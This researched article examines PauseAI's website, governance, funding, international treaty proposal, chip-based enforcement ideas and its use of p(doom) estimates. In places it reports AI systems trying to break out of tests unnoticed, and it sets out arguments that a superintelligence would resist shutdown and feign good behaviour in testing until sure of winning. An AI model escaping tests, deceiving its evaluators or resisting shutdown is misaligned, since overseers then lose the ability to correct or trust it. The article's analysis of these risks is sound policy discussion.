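# PauseAI.info: the website of the campaign to pause frontier AI

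## What the site is, who runs it and how its pages are edited

PauseAI.info is the website of PauseAI Global, an international campaign group registered in the Netherlands. The group wants governments to halt the training of more powerful general-purpose AI systems until people know how to build them safely and can keep them under democratic control. It uses the site to argue for this pause, answer objections, and suggest actions for visitors who agree, such as writing to a politician or joining a local group. The site's source text is in a public repository, so anyone can propose a change to almost any page, though PauseAI may reject it.

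### Origins

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, but no such pause followed. That May Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, put his job as head of a software firm on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. He had become worried about AI after reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

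Meindertsma was concerned that companies were making AI more capable very quickly while research on alignment (making a system pursue the goals its makers or users intend) lagged behind. If the gap persists, somebody may eventually build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, without a dependable way to set its goals. Such a system might kill everyone in pursuit of something nobody asked for, or take permanent control of human affairs. Researchers call this an existential risk, which is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over its future. PauseAI objects to the next generation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and not to spam filters or chess programs. GPT-4 was a frontier system in 2023 but is now far less capable than the leading systems.

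The letter asked companies to pause for a fixed period, while PauseAI asks governments for a treaty and a pause that lasts until a condition is met. Its public statement used to call the pause "temporary", but PauseAI dropped the word around September 2025 because some readers took it as a prediction that the safety problem would be solved soon. More than 700 people had signed the statement by then, and PauseAI told them they could write in to have their names removed.

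### What a visitor finds

In December 2025 PauseAI listed as its "basics" the FAQ, the treaty proposal, and pages on AI risks, extinction, urgency, dangerous capabilities and how a pause could go wrong. These pages are for newcomers. A separate page of counterarguments is useful to sceptics and, probably as often, to volunteers preparing to talk to them. Journalists and letter-writers looking for a figure to quote can use the opinion polls, the record of AI incidents and a list of well-known people's p(doom), their stated probability that AI leads to a very bad outcome such as extinction.

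The action guides are written for readers who already agree with the campaign. They cover flyering, organising a protest, writing press releases and lobbying American politicians, and the site also has a tool for composing emails. Event pages and news posts change through the year. In early 2026 PauseAI was advertising a demonstration outside the European Parliament and a petition for an AI summit in India, alongside a job vacancy and a page on tax-deductible donations.

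PauseAI also publishes its theory of change, core values, communication strategy and a roadmap that depends on its budget. These pages are probably most useful to volunteers and donors, but anyone can read them.

### How a page changes

Most pages are text files in Markdown, a simple notation in which, for example, a hash sign marks a heading. They live on GitHub, a service where programmers store code and keep a record of every change. PauseAI's instructions of March 2026 describe a route for people who do not write code:

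1. The contributor opens Decap CMS, an editor that runs in the web browser, and logs in with a GitHub account.
2. If she has no permission to publish by herself, Decap prompts her to create a "fork", her own copy of the repository.
3. She writes the text and gives it a title and a slug (the last part of the page's address). A description, image, author and date are optional.
4. She saves the draft and changes its status to "In Review". Decap turns her work into a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can accept or reject.
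5. Netlify, the company that hosts the site, builds a preview in which reviewers can read the new text in place.
6. A maintainer merges the pull request, and Netlify publishes the result automatically.

Programmers can skip the editor, change the file directly and open the pull request themselves. A much shorter and apparently older set of PauseAI instructions described only this method, and pointed to a repository under Meindertsma's personal account, whereas the current one belongs to the organisation. The homepage and a few other special pages still can't be edited in the web editor, because their text is mixed in with program code. The homepage's "Latest News" panel also shows items that don't go through pull request review, which it fetches from PauseAI's Substack newsletter and sorts by date among the site's own posts.

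Old previews of the site stay online, so readers can trace some edits. In preview number 150 of the donation page, from some time after February 2024, PauseAI said that it could not afford full-time staff and still ran on volunteer work. By March 2026 PauseAI had cut that sentence, which was no longer true, and had moved community projects to the top of the list of things that donations pay for. But the page still listed "15+ protests in 7 countries", although PauseAI had held protests in thirteen countries on a single day in May 2024, before the Seoul AI summit. The tally had therefore been out of date for at least 22 months, even though PauseAI had revised other parts of the page. The low figure also made the group look less active to potential donors, so neglect is a likelier explanation than spin.

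Translation needs even less human attention. The build system can send text to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to be translated for another language or region, and PauseAI tells contributors they can let this run automatically. It asks anyone who makes a substantial change to prominent text to "consider" checking the translations as well as the original, and the previews include them for that purpose. But the instructions do not require a speaker of the language to approve the translation. A mistranslated caveat could go live without anyone at PauseAI having read it, so the English page is the more reliable source for the group's exact position.

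### "Community-edited", by comparison with Wikipedia

PauseAI.info has an open repository, so outsiders can propose changes and see the history of the text. The site is community-edited in that sense, but it works quite differently from Wikipedia, the best-known community-edited site.

According to PauseAI's instructions, some people can publish changes to the site independently, but everyone else must wait for one of them to check a proposed change before it appears. The instructions do not identify these people or give grounds for refusing a proposal. On the English Wikipedia, by contrast, anyone can change most articles. Those changes appear immediately, and other editors check them afterwards.

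The rules on content differ more. Wikipedia requires its editors to write from a neutral point of view and to support claims with reliable published sources. PauseAI's instructions for contributors cover slugs, image folders and redirects, and contain no rule on sourcing or neutrality. A campaign has no duty to be neutral about its own demand, but without a sourcing rule, good sourcing on a given page depends on whoever wrote and reviewed it.

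By March 2026 the site's repository had recorded 2,175 commits, or saved sets of changes, which is about two a day since the spring of 2023. This may understate the amount of editing, because PauseAI asks maintainers to squash each pull request into a single commit when they merge it. But the total includes code repairs as well as changes to the prose, and one busy developer can make hundreds of commits. The project is clearly active, but the count doesn't show how many people work on it.

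### Who answers for the text

PauseAI Global maintains the site, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information* as it stood in May 2026. Its legal entity is Stichting PauseAI, a Dutch foundation established on 13 February 2024, nine months after the campaign began. The foundation has had charitable tax status since the day it was established. Meindertsma chairs the board, Michiel van den Ingh is treasurer and Otto Barten is secretary. None of them receives a salary for board work.

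National chapters decide their own strategy and typically run their own websites, so a statement by PauseAI Germany, for example, is not automatically a statement by PauseAI.info. But in their June 2026 appeal for donors, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes described a federation whose chapters all adopt the same core values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. A chapter may add to these documents but may not contradict them. It uses the PauseAI name under a licence that Global can revoke, and Global was also working towards control of the domains and social media channels that chapters depend on.

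Until late 2025, a leadership group of around twenty people steered PauseAI, with a different subset attending each meeting and much of the decision-making happening on the chat platform Discord. In December 2025 a small paid executive team took over, and senior volunteers and chapter leaders now give their views through an advisory council. Maxime Fournes became chief executive after about ten years in deep learning and then two years of unpaid work for PauseAI, mostly building up the French chapter. Meindertsma stayed on the board. For the website, this means that a paid team with a communications director now looks after the common message instead of a shifting group of volunteers.

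PauseAI US is outside this structure. Da Rui and Fournes call it a distinct entity with its own leadership and approach, and it raises its own money. One commenter under their post accepted that the two bodies are formally independent but objected that the post left out how closely they had worked together at the start. Another pointed out that as long as they share a name, the public will credit or blame both for what either does. Both points are reasonable, but Global is still responsible for PauseAI.info.

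### Money

PauseAI seems to have first received substantial money for staff in 2025. Around September it announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter, and advertised four paid posts: a policy director, a community manager and leaders for the British and French chapters. In June 2026 its leaders still listed a policy director among the people they would hire if they had about $1 million a year. They wanted one to make the group's demands "rigorous", which is relevant when reading the site's treaty proposal.

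According to da Rui and Fournes, PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in total since 2023, across more than fifteen countries. They cited the low figure as proof of efficiency while asking for donations, so an audited figure would be useful. The foundation's first financial year ran from February 2024 to the end of 2025, and it had promised an annual report within six months of the year's end.

According to the same appeal, the money would run out in October 2026. Surviving with just the executive team and two training conferences a year would cost $300,000 annually. Fournes later told a reader that a significant new donation should add two months, which moves the date to about December. He wrote that if the money did run out, PauseAI would go back to a volunteer-driven structure.

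The shortage affected chapters too. *One year of PauseAI UK* reported that Global could fund the British chapter only until the end of June 2026, and PauseAI UK said in a separate appeal that its reserves would cover about three months of minimal spending. The French chapter was in a better position, with more than a hundred paying members and staff on its own payroll. It was still active after the October deadline. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) reported that it called a march for 14 November from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one. Because the French chapter funds itself, the march is weak evidence about Global's condition.

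It is unclear whether Global has found money to last beyond December 2026. In late November, Gates (2026) wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups were very underfunded compared with the rest of the AI safety field and could use more money within weeks.

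## The proposed treaty and the answers to objections against a pause

PauseAI wants an international treaty that forbids anyone to train a more powerful general AI system unless they can guarantee that it is safe. It has rewritten the proposal at least twice. PauseAI (2024), dated 9 October, called for a halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4 and for every UN member state to sign the treaty. PauseAI (2025), dated 4 February, removed GPT-4 from the headline demand and discussed in more detail how countries could agree on a treaty. PauseAI (2026), dated 5 April, also includes a rule for what happens once somebody knows how to build a safe superhuman system.

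### What the treaty would require

The February 2025 version starts by proposing an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. New training runs would need the agency's approval if they exceeded a certain size, such as one billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). The agency would also decide whether to approve deployments, after testers had tried to make the model misbehave, and would hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research.

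A much stricter rule applies to "general" systems, which nobody may train without a guarantee of safety. A model falls under this rule if it meets any one of three conditions:

1. It has more than 10^12 (a trillion) parameters.
2. Its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, or arithmetic operations.
3. Its developers expect it to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

In October 2024 the third condition was capabilities "expected to exceed GPT-4". PauseAI later replaced this vague comparison with a number, but the threshold stayed roughly the same, since GPT-4 scored about 86% on MMLU.

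If alignment turns out to be unsolvable, the ban on training would never end. If somebody solves it, PauseAI would still allow deployment only under "strong democratic control", and only after independent testers had found no dangerous capabilities. By April 2026 the proposal called the agency the AI Safety Agency, and a large enough coalition of countries could veto the deployment of even a safe superhuman system, for instance because they objected to its values or to the instructions its makers give it. The proposal would also ban training with copyrighted material and make AI developers liable when criminals use their systems, mainly to slow companies down.

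The 2024 version relied on summits to produce the treaty. By February 2025 PauseAI had noticed that the summits produced nothing binding, and it asked for a new process that is fast, includes the United States and China, and gives no single country a veto. It did not explain how to set one up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the coalition's executive council would begin with those two members and decide unanimously, giving each a veto. A great power would probably accept this more easily, but it also makes deadlock likely.

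In 2026 PauseAI's homepage quoted a call to prohibit superintelligence, which sounds different from a pause. The call comes from the Future of Life Institute, whose announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists signatories as far apart as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the broadcaster Steve Bannon. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, as it stood in April 2026, likewise defines a pause as an international ban on creating superintelligent AI. But the proposed treaty would restrict training runs far below superintelligence, because nobody can tell in advance which run will produce it. The aim hasn't changed, although someone who supports the prohibition may not realise how much the treaty would cover. PauseAI has also been inconsistent about calling the pause temporary. It removed "temporary" from its public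 statement in 2025, yet in May 2026 a preview build of the site still described its proposal as a "temporary pause".

### Where the thresholds fall

Researchers estimate the computing effort behind a model with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, a model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training uses about four more per parameter to correct the model.

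Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the proposed limit of 10^25 FLOP. The 405-billion-parameter version, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the limit. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a limit that PauseAI introduced as "more powerful than GPT-4" would probably have prohibited GPT-4 itself.

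Even the smaller Llama is a borderline case under the exam condition. Meta reported that it scored 83.6% or 86.0% on MMLU, depending on how the questions were posed, so the treaty would have to specify the testing method in some detail.

Small models have since far surpassed GPT-4. A model with 30 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, ordinary by 2026, needs about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP. It stays under both size limits, but the treaty would forbid training it if it beats GPT-4 on the exam. Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, is over the parameter limit, with slightly over a trillion parameters. But it uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, and only those count in the formula. With 15.5 trillion tokens, its training compute comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

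PauseAI's *FAQ*, as it stood on 30 April 2026, says that "almost all currently existing AI would be legal". This is true if spam filters and route planners count as AI, but not for the leading chatbots, which by 2026 are all far beyond GPT-4. Perhaps PauseAI means that companies could keep offering the models they have already trained. A ban on training can't apply to those models, but the deployment rule might, and the February 2025 text doesn't exempt them.

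The one-billion-parameter clause covers much smaller models. OpenAI's GPT-2, a 2019 text generator that often drifted off topic, had 1.5 billion parameters, and so does the largest version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition program. PauseAI exempts narrow systems, such as image recognition for cancer diagnosis, from the stricter rule but not explicitly from this one. A university group might therefore need a licence from an international agency to train a speech recogniser, though the training would still be legal in PauseAI's sense. The copyright ban applies to models of any size, and nearly every language model is trained on copyrighted text.

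The one-billion figure is only an example, and PauseAI could easily raise it. A bigger weakness of the February 2025 proposal is that it has no procedure for changing its thresholds. LawAI calls updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because a fixed threshold may come to cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. The MIRI agreement lets a technical body revise the thresholds, and the body's director can make emergency changes lasting up to thirty days.

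### How inspectors would catch a forbidden training run

PauseAI bases its case for enforcement on hardware. According to PauseAI, GPT-4's training used 25,000 Nvidia chips that cost about $10,000 each, or about $250 million in total. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces roughly 90% of modern AI chips. Governments that control a few such companies could control who trains large models.

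The Pause Button page lists ten ways to check compliance. Satellites and infrared sensors can find data centres by their shape and heat, unless the owner hides them underground. Investigators can look for unusual electricity use, customs records and payments, though a country that makes its own chips leaves fewer traces. Whistleblowers may come forward. Inspectors can visit data centres, chip factories and AI developers if the host country lets them in. Chips can also report their location or use, but someone could fake the location or alter the firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip.

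Meindertsma and seven co-authors developed the idea further in a white paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). They proposed combining controls inside chips with a registry of who owns them and legal limits on production and export. They preferred compute thresholds to tests for dangerous capabilities, since a test can miss a danger that nobody thought of. But they accepted that better algorithms would soon make any fixed threshold obsolete, so they proposed an expert panel to lower the threshold when a model reaches a known level of performance with less computing.

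Offline licensing is the nearest thing in the paper to an actual pause button. An authority gives each chip a budget of operations, and the chip counts them as it works. When the budget runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner obtains a new licence. To impose a pause, the authority simply refuses to renew. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can unlock remotely, so the basic technique exists. The paper compares it with four other controls:

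| Control | How it would work | Ready in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Chips need a new licence after a set amount of computing | Within a year, by firmware update | Owners could tamper with firmware or forge licences |
| Fixed sets | Rules cap how many chips can connect, or how fast | Under a year | Developers can spread training over separate sites |
| Model locking | Chips encrypt the finished model and an outside body holds the key | 1–5 years | The developer can still misuse the model internally |
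| FlexHEGs | A supervisor processor in a tamper-proof box watches each chip | Several years | Needs much more research |
| FLOP caps | Hardware shuts down at a fixed limit | Several years | Developers could split one run into many |

The controls that governments could have soon are easy to cheat, and robust ones need years of work. Fixed sets of controls may already be failing. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which training across distant sites needed about a hundredth of the usual data traffic between chips. Inspectors would also have to tell harmless computing from dangerous computing. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledged this difficulty for MIRI's treaty.

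### Limits on publishing and on better chips

PauseAI expects that training a superintelligence may one day cost a few thousand dollars or less. Tracking large chip purchases would then be useless, so in its long-term section PauseAI suggests that governments consider limiting the publication of more efficient training algorithms and of methods that get more out of finished models. It also suggests that they consider limiting progress in chip design, chip manufacturing, and new kinds of computing such as quantum computers.

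The clauses limiting publications and faster chips would have far greater downsides than the rest of the proposal. PauseAI's own example of a risky publication is the paper that introduced the Transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. Biologists also use the Transformer to study proteins, and translators rely on it daily. A censor in 2017 could hardly have known which use would matter most. A limit on faster chips would hold back weather forecasting and drug research along with AI.

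The 2024 and 2025 versions suggest enforcing a publication ban the way states enforce bans on illegal pornography. The comparison is poor because a police officer can recognise an illegal image, whereas an improvement in training is mathematics that may have many legitimate uses. The April 2026 version cites biosecurity, where PauseAI says limits on publication have worked "quite effectively". The record is mixed. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to withhold details of experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets, but it changed its mind within months and both journals published the papers. The proposal also doesn't discuss the serious free-speech challenges that any law making it a crime to share an algorithm would face, at least in the United States.

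### Overhang and lost research

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a well-known case against a pause in her 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* quotes her central passage and tries to answer it. Belrose points out that chips would keep improving during a pause. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold in twenty years. She argues that developers could use all this extra computing power at once when the pause ended, so AI would leap ahead instead of advancing in steps. Researchers would lose the chance to find and fix each system's faults before a much stronger one arrived.

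PauseAI answers that it would also pause relevant hardware progress, and that nobody should lift the pause before they know how to build safe AI. But its proposal says only that governments "should consider" limits on hardware progress. The answer also assumes that governments will maintain the pause until they know how to build safe AI, and Belrose thinks they probably won't.

Still, the overhang seems less alarming when compared with the growth that a pause would prevent. The computing power used to train top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues, or about 4.5-fold a year. At that pace, a 16-fold increase takes less than two years. A ten-year pause might therefore end with a jump equal to two years of ordinary growth, which is bad, but the pause would still have avoided about eight years of growth. New algorithms and a rush of investment could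 make the jump larger.

Belrose also argued that safety researchers need powerful models to study, and that they made little progress before such models existed. PauseAI would let the agency approve certain training runs for safety research. But the agency could approve a run only if it was assured that the run was safe, and researchers would often need the run to find that out. The objection has lost some force since 2023, because researchers now have models far stronger than GPT-4 to study, if the treaty lets them keep these models.

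### China and less careful developers

Another objection is that every country gains by continuing while others stop, so some will refuse to sign or will cheat. The most careful developers would then pause and the least careful would take the lead. Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirizes opponents who hear "treaty" and keep attacking a one-sided pause. It's a fair complaint about many debates, but Belrose makes the objection while accepting that a good pause would be international. She doubts that governments would ever agree to one.

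One of PauseAI's answers undermines another. The February 2026 version of PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* says that a ban in the United States, or even just in California, would be enough, since China and the rest of the world "seem pretty far behind". On its Pause Button page, PauseAI says that no single country can be expected to pause, because the economic incentives are too strong. Both claims could be true, but a ban that would be enough is no reason for optimism if the United States can't be expected to adopt it alone. The claim about China is also out of date. PauseAI was already making it in October 2024, and by late 2026 the best Chinese models trailed the American leaders by months, so an American ban alone might gain very little time.

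The FAQ adds that China has stricter AI rules than almost anyone and did not allow chatbots, or training on internet data, until September 2023. Chinese companies had to wait until the end of August 2023 to open their chatbots to the public. But they were already training on web text, and that summer's rules required data to come from lawful sources rather than lifting a general ban. Much of the strictness concerns what chatbots may say, and a government can restrict that while still racing to build better chatbots.

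The FAQ also says that China was the only country to mention a possible pause when the UN Security Council discussed AI in July 2023. This stretches what the Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, said. China Daily (2023) reported that he wanted to ensure that mankind could "press the stop button at critical moments". He was asking for human control over AI systems and did not propose to stop developing them. The record of the Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) shows that Mozambique came closer to PauseAI's position when it called for a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI poses an existential risk. Zhang also opposed "exclusive clubs" and "decoupling", whereas PauseAI's enforcement plan depends on a supply chain that Western countries and Taiwan already use to restrict China.

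A deal is still possible, and PauseAI is right that China might want one if it bound everyone, but the difficulty is verification. The London think tank Chatham House judges enforceable agreements politically untenable for both countries at present. The United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training processes, which several of PauseAI's ten verification methods require.

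The feasibility page cites earlier treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the Biological Weapons Convention. The second is an awkward precedent, since the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. For countries that break an AI treaty, PauseAI suggests sanctions and, in extreme cases, military intervention. It is candid about this but spends only one sentence on it, and a pause that could start a war needs a fuller defence.

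PauseAI also answers the objection that a pause would let less safety-minded companies catch up with the current leaders. It says nobody could build unsafe AI afterwards, because the pause would last until developers could prove their systems safe. This holds only if the treaty remains in force after the pause and binds the companies that caught up.

### Secret projects and smaller training runs

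One objection is that a ban might drive development underground. PauseAI thinks that governments would notice at least some of the chip purchases, and that non-state groups would need at least a decade longer than the big companies to train a human-level system in secret. It gives no source for the decade figure. *AI breakout time* explains that chokepoints help because investigators can trace a $400 million chip-making machine much more easily than a $40,000 chip. But the essay adds that a pause would also need controls on the chips already in circulation. The Pause Button page mostly proposes to list the owners of these chips and get them to install new firmware.

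It would be harder still to stop progress that doesn't need a bigger training run.

 

Developers can improve a model with better algorithms, or by letting it reason for longer before it answers, and a limit on training compute prevents neither. The post *Is pausing AI possible?* argues for pursuing a pause anyway, but a critic replied that a strictly enforced compute threshold would probably make AI development only two to four times slower, and that it is misleading to call such measures pauses. PauseAI concedes much of this. It added the capability condition to cover small but dangerous models, but admits that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. It also supports a pause on relevant algorithms, while acknowledging that software is harder to trace than hardware. This objection is the most damaging of the practical ones, because fully answering it would require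 the control of research and publishing that makes the long-term clauses so burdensome. Scher and colleagues would prohibit dangerous AI research outright, but they similarly warn that new development methods could weaken their agreement.

### A pause that never ends

PauseAI accepts that fear of AI could become a taboo, so that humanity never gets the benefits and faces other dangers without AI's help. It proposes to prevent this by stating clearly when development should resume, but its pages give different conditions. The proposal requires a guarantee of safety, and the FAQ requires "provably safe AI". The page on how a pause could go wrong requires proof in one place and a "good enough consensus" in another, without saying whose. A consensus might form within some years, but it may be impossible to prove mathematically that a large neural network will always behave safely, in which case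 a pause that required proof would be permanent.

Belrose fears that a global authority strong enough to enforce a pause would greatly raise the risk of permanent tyranny. PauseAI answers a related worry, that a single international laboratory would concentrate too much power, by pointing out that it doesn't propose one. But its proposed agency would decide who may train large models, and under the plan on the Pause Button page, a licensing authority would hold the cryptographic keys to the world's AI chips. PauseAI relies on democratic control to prevent abuse but leaves that control largely undefined. The coalition veto of April 2026 spreads power among more countries, but it also lets them prolong the pause after researchers have solved the safety problem.

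## How the site argues that AI is dangerous: expert estimates and replies to sceptics

A treaty as strict as PauseAI's is worth its costs only if the danger is grave. The main case for this is PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, as it stood on 1 February 2026. With a few additions from the FAQ, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems keep getting more capable, and one of them may become superintelligent within years or even months.
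2. Nobody knows how to make such a system want what people want, or how to stop it once it is smarter than they are.
3. Whatever its goal, a superintelligence would probably seek more resources and resist any attempt to switch it off, so a misaligned one could wipe out humanity.
4. AI companies can't wait for a solution, because they are racing each other.
5. Governments therefore have to stop them.

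PauseAI gives more evidence for the growth in AI capabilities than for its other claims. Its page *Why we might have superintelligence sooner than most think* points out that chips, data and algorithms are all improving and that the gains multiply. For example, OpenAI trained ChatGPT on 10,000 chips, while Meta announced that it would have 600,000 newer ones. But the page describes Claude 3, released in March 2024, as Anthropic's latest model, so it leaves out most of the progress that would support its case.

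The evidence on control is more mixed. PauseAI links to cases of AI systems that learned the wrong goal, and notes that Anthropic admits it hasn't solved alignment. Its most vivid example is ChaosGPT, a program built on GPT-4 that somebody instructed to destroy humanity. The program looked up the most powerful nuclear bomb and tweeted about it. This shows that people can give an AI terrible instructions, but not that an AI will develop such goals by itself. Events in the summer of 2026 are better evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI systems had tried to break out of tests at two companies, whose staff didn't notice at first. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, blamed how fast the companies were moving. Her explanation also supports the premise about competition, on which PauseAI says little more than that "various incentives" force companies to race.

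PauseAI relies on a theory and an analogy to argue that a superintelligence might kill everyone. The theory is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, continued existence and no interference. The analogy is with humans, who have ruined the habitats of many animals without hating them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that only 21% of the AI professionals it surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, so PauseAI is right to explain it. The weakest step is PauseAI's later claim that even if almost every AI behaves well, "a single rogue AI is all it takes". This assumes that neither people nor the well-behaved systems could stop the rogue one, and the page gives no argument for that.

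PauseAI also worries about a superintelligence that obeys perfectly, because whoever operated it would have enormous power. Readers who think rogue AI is science fiction could still accept this point.

PauseAI uses the page to answer several common doubts. Some people think a superintelligence would be stuck inside a computer. PauseAI replies that people routinely connect AI to the internet, where it could hack machines or pay and deceive people. Others object that a chatbot is just a statistical model without consciousness. PauseAI agrees that chatbots probably aren't conscious but says that this doesn't make them harmless. It also argues that people couldn't rely on turning a dangerous AI off, because a superintelligence would foresee this and behave nicely until it was sure of winning. That is possible, but then good behaviour in tests proves very little, and PauseAI would have to explain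 what evidence could show that a system was safe.

### The p(doom) list

None of these arguments yields a probability, so PauseAI collects other people's. On 5 May 2026 PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* had 26 estimates, 22 from named individuals and four from surveys or groups of forecasters. Visitors can click on a percentage to open its source. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which cites PauseAI among its sources, gives these figures for some of the same people:

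| Person | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.9% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of MIRI | over 95% |
| Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety | over 80% |
| Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy | 50% |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer | 20% |
| Vitalik Buterin, founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum | 10% |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer | under 0.01% |

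Nine of the ten individuals at the top of PauseAI's list work on AI safety, fund it, write about it or campaign for it. LeCun is the only individual on the list who dismisses the risk outright. The list could have included others who do, such as the software engineer Grady Booch, whose estimate is about 0% in Sizzltek's copy of the equivalent Wikipedia table.

PauseAI warns at the top of the list that people define doom differently and often give no time horizon. Meindertsma's own figure is 40%, and he explains that the other 60% consists largely of "we can pause", so his estimate already includes the chance that his campaign succeeds. In early 2024, PauseAI included notes that Geoffrey Hinton's figure was for extinction within 30 years if AI went unregulated and that Buterin's referred specifically to an AI takeover. By November 2024 both notes were gone, and the list was longer and less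 exact. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, does this better in its table, which records, for example, that Toby Ord gave a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120.

Even Yudkowsky, who is second on the list, has doubts about assigning a p(doom) at all. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for his book with Nate Soares, expresses concern about the practice.

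In November 2024, PauseAI listed the lowest estimates first, with LeCun at the top. By May 2026 it had reversed the order, putting Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky first, and added five comparisons with other risks: one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, ten pulls, a gunshot wound to the chest, a year of weekly BASE jumping (parachuting from cliffs or buildings), and the yearly risk of a shark attack.

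The comparisons are useful because few people have a feel for what 15% means. One pull in Russian roulette has a one in six, or 17%, chance of killing the player, which is just below the estimate of AI risk from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The chance of dying within ten pulls is 1 − (5/6)^10, or 84%, if the player spins the cylinder each time.

But the odds of a revolver firing follow from its six chambers, and researchers have counted deaths from gunshots and parachute jumps. No such record exists for superintelligence. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Hinton as saying that anybody who estimates such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Comparing a guess with a measured risk makes the guess look more precise than it is.

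The time periods don't match either. The shark figure is for one year, while a 10% chance of catastrophe over a century, spread evenly, is about 0.1% a year. The list would still show the 10% beside the yearly shark figure. Most people also survive shark attacks. In another way, the comparisons make AI look too mild, since Russian roulette kills only one person, who agreed to play.

Several entries were out of date in May 2026. PauseAI still listed LeCun as working at Meta, though he had left to found AMI Labs, and Lina Khan as head of the Federal Trade Commission, which she had left in January 2025. It correctly called Jan Leike a former alignment lead at OpenAI, but didn't mention that he and Karnofsky had since joined Anthropic, which is relevant to weighing their opinions.

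The estimates have problems too. Leike's range of 10–90% is close to "I don't know", yet PauseAI ranks him between two people at about 50%. It places Hinton just below 30% and notes that he "recently" called the chance of a good outcome "kinda 50-50", but the note has said "recently" since at least November 2024. In September 2026 Axios gave his estimate as 10–20%. In LeCun's entry, doom is less likely than an asteroid, but Axios quotes him as saying it is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, which is a far weaker claim because nuclear war is much more probable than a giant asteroid. Amodei's 10–25% still holds, but it covers outcomes short of extinction.

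### Where the survey figures come from

In its FAQ of 30 April 2026, PauseAI says that AI safety researchers put the risk at between 2% and 97%, with an average of 30%. For AI researchers in general, it gives a mean of about 14% and a median of 5%.

The 30% comes from a May 2021 survey sent to about 117 people at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, of whom 44 replied. It asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, not how likely extinction was. One respondent pointed out that this could include a wonderful future that might have been better still. The mean answer to a second question, about AI systems that don't do what their users intended, was 40%.

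A reader who summarised the survey at the time warned others not to cite it as experts predicting a 30% chance of doom. On 1 January 2026, PauseAI's page of polls repeated this summary almost word for word but left out the warning. A larger survey was available. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke et al., 2021) received replies from 75 of 135 safety and governance researchers. The respondents' mean estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 23%, and the median was 10%.

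The 14% comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 responded. They had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, they gave 14% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" and 24% to "extremely good", a figure PauseAI doesn't mention. PauseAI also says on its extinction page that the 14% is for a superintelligence "vastly more intelligent than humans", which would be much more capable than the machines described in the question.

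The mean is nearly three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that a quarter of respondents answered 0% and 9% answered at least 50%.

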